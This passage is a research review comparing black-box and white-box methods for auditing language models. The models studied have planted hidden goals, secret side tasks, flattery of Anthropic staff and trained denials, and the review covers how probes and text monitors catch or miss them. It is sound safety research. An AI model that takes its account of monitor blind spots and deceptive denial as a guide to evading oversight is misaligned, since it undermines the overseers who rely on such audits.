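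Another hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, perhaps because nothing in the general prompts made the user's identity relevant. With scaffolded user sampling, the model generated messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the less resistant models.

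### Getting a model to tell a secret

Black-box methods also did best in an earlier set of games with simpler secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

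An AI auditor received the results of one technique at a time and guessed the secret. In all three cases, the most effective techniques relied on prefilling, in which the researchers started the model's reply, for example with "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved on simple baselines, but by less.

The auditors in these games were smaller than the models they studied, and two of the three games used an auditor with only about four billion weights. This probably favours prefilling, which can produce the secret in plain words, over a list of features that the auditor has to interpret. The games were also much easier than a real audit, because the auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, a random guess had an even chance of being right.

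### A bias that direct tests missed

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found a case where a model's internals revealed something that the obvious output test missed. They gave language models the financial profiles of 1,000 loan applicants and asked whether each applicant was a good or bad credit risk. The usual black-box test for bias is to change the stated gender and see whether the answer changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the gender shifted the average probability of "bad" by less than one percentage point.

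For the white-box test, they removed gender from the profiles and changed it in the activations instead. They found a direction v in the activations that runs from masculine to feminine, and replaced the activations h with

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v.$$

Here v̂ is the same direction with length 1, and ρ measures how far h already lies from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender the model has inferred from the rest of the profile. The researchers then varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), recorded the model's answers and fitted a straight line to them. A slope near zero would mean gender had little effect on the decision.

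The slope for Llama 3.1 8B was about −5 points, so the model treated applicants as safer when its internal representation of them was more feminine. But steering can put a model in a state that no real applicant's profile would produce. To check whether real inputs had the same effect, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the profiles without stating a gender. They took the names from American birth records, which show what share of the babies with each name were girls.

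| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Names given almost only to girls or to boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, adapted for finance | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The numbers are percentage points, and a negative number means that the model gave women a lower probability of bad credit. The steering column is a slope and the others are differences between groups, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, for three of the four models, the steering result is closer to the result with names than to the result with stated gender. For Qwen 2.5 7B, all three results are similar. For Fin-Llama3, the direct test even showed the wrong direction.

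Names can suggest age or ethnicity as well as gender, so this check isn't perfect. It is also a black-box test, so an auditor who had thought of it could have found the bias without access to the internals. The researchers learned from the steering result that there was something to look for.

Their results on simulated court cases are less secure. Saul-7B, a model adapted for legal work, read something a defendant had said and decided whether to convict. The effect of steering it from white to Black depended on which collection of texts the steering direction was derived from. One direction raised the conviction rate by about 20 percentage points, and another raised it by less than five. When the researchers instead stated the defendant's race in the prompt, the model convicted Black defendants about 15 percentage points less often than white ones. The model clearly responds to race, but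 an auditor couldn't tell from these results how it would treat real defendants.

### Watching an agent at work

An auditor examines a model for a few days or weeks, while a monitor has to check every step an agent takes in use, so the monitor's cost matters much more. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that read activations with monitors that read text. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task.

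After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and read the agent's activations during its answer, "No". If the agent was working on its side task, this answer was a lie. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning.

On a set of tasks called SHADE-Arena, the best probe scored 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a company would only use strict ones. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

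Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of harmful steps. In a million steps, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

The text monitors could probably have done better. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agents' reasoning from them because future models may not reason in readable text, but developers can still read it today. They also tried commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as monitors, which did worse because their providers blocked many of the requests. The results don't show how much a company would gain by adding a probe to a text monitor, and the gain would be small if both miss the same steps.

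Probes have a clearer advantage when the text contains no evidence. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had, so someone reading only the denials couldn't tell which model was lying. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two models with a score of 99.5%.

Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the probe's median score was 90.8%, while a much simpler method scored 91.3%. The simpler method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". An auditor with access to log-probabilities but not activations could therefore have done about as well on a typical model.

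A probe that flags nothing can also mislead an auditor. One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions said that the user was a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal as lies when it was talking to business customers, but only 2% when it was talking to users of the free version. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe worked correctly, but an auditor who tested only the free version would still have missed the goal.

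### Are planted behaviours realistic?

A model trained to deny something might not be lying when it denies it. If someone trains a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had built for experiments like these, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. When a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying.

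They therefore built 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They tested four detectors on these models and on models that were simply told to lie. Each score averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
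| Probe on a follow-up question, "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Log-probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector was a language model that read the written reasoning, and it scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, so the test favoured it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven of these models and got much better results from probes that used more training data and read several layers at once. Some of the improvement comes from a more forgiving measure, which doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance, but even on that measure Cooney and colleagues' best probe had scored only 0.75. Their results seem to have understated what probes can do, at least on models of this kind.

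Another way to avoid the problem is to study behaviour that nobody planted for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects, but the models sometimes give a true answer anyway, which suggests that they have learned the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used 90 questions on such subjects to test methods on two Qwen3 models.

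The simplest lie detector worked very well. The researchers showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. The results were close to those of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. Probes did worse on one model and about as well on the other, but took less compute to run.

The models answered more truthfully when auditors had them continue raw text or fine-tuned them on honest answers about other subjects. Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of relevant facts that the smaller model revealed over ten attempts per question from 26% to 73%. Having the models write the user's turn had worked well on planted secrets, but here it made their answers less honest than usual, so a ranking of techniques from one kind of secret may not hold for another. Censorship is also an imperfect substitute for an unknown danger, because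 the auditors knew what the models were hiding.

Planted behaviours could distort the comparison in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. But if the model has learned only a reflex, there may be no hidden belief for a probe to find, and the tools would look worse than they are.

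The weakness of the AI auditors also matters, but it isn't the whole explanation, since the people in the sandbagging game struggled to use their probes too. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of a list of features, but it would also ask better questions in an ordinary chat, so the gap between the two methods might grow or shrink. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with stronger auditors.

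### Do auditors need white-box access?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Cyberey and colleagues agree, arguing that black-box tests find only the failures that someone can write a test for. In their credit example, the obvious test missed most of the bias in Llama 3.1 8B. But auditors have limited time, and in the games with planted secrets they found more per audit by trying many unusual prompts than by using white-box methods.

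Both arguments can be right, because even the best available audit methods can be insufficient. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate over all the tools was 22.2%, so a black-box audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that such a model has no hidden behaviour. A white-box audit that found nothing with those tools would be no stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues are right about the limits of black-box tests, but access to the internals may not overcome those limits with current tools.

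For monitoring, white-box methods take less effort than black-box ones. A text monitor runs a second large model over everything the agent does, whereas a probe does a small calculation on activations that the agent produces anyway. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their text monitors used orders of magnitude more compute than their probes. Developers also already have their own models' activations, so they don't have to negotiate access or worry about leaks.

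Prefilling, user sampling and text completion count as black-box methods because they need only inputs and outputs, but many commercial services don't offer all of them. An outside auditor who can only chat with the model has the same access as the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time. If the developer won't share activations, the auditor could still ask to write the start of the model's replies and to have it continue raw text, since neither requires the developer to reveal weights or activations.
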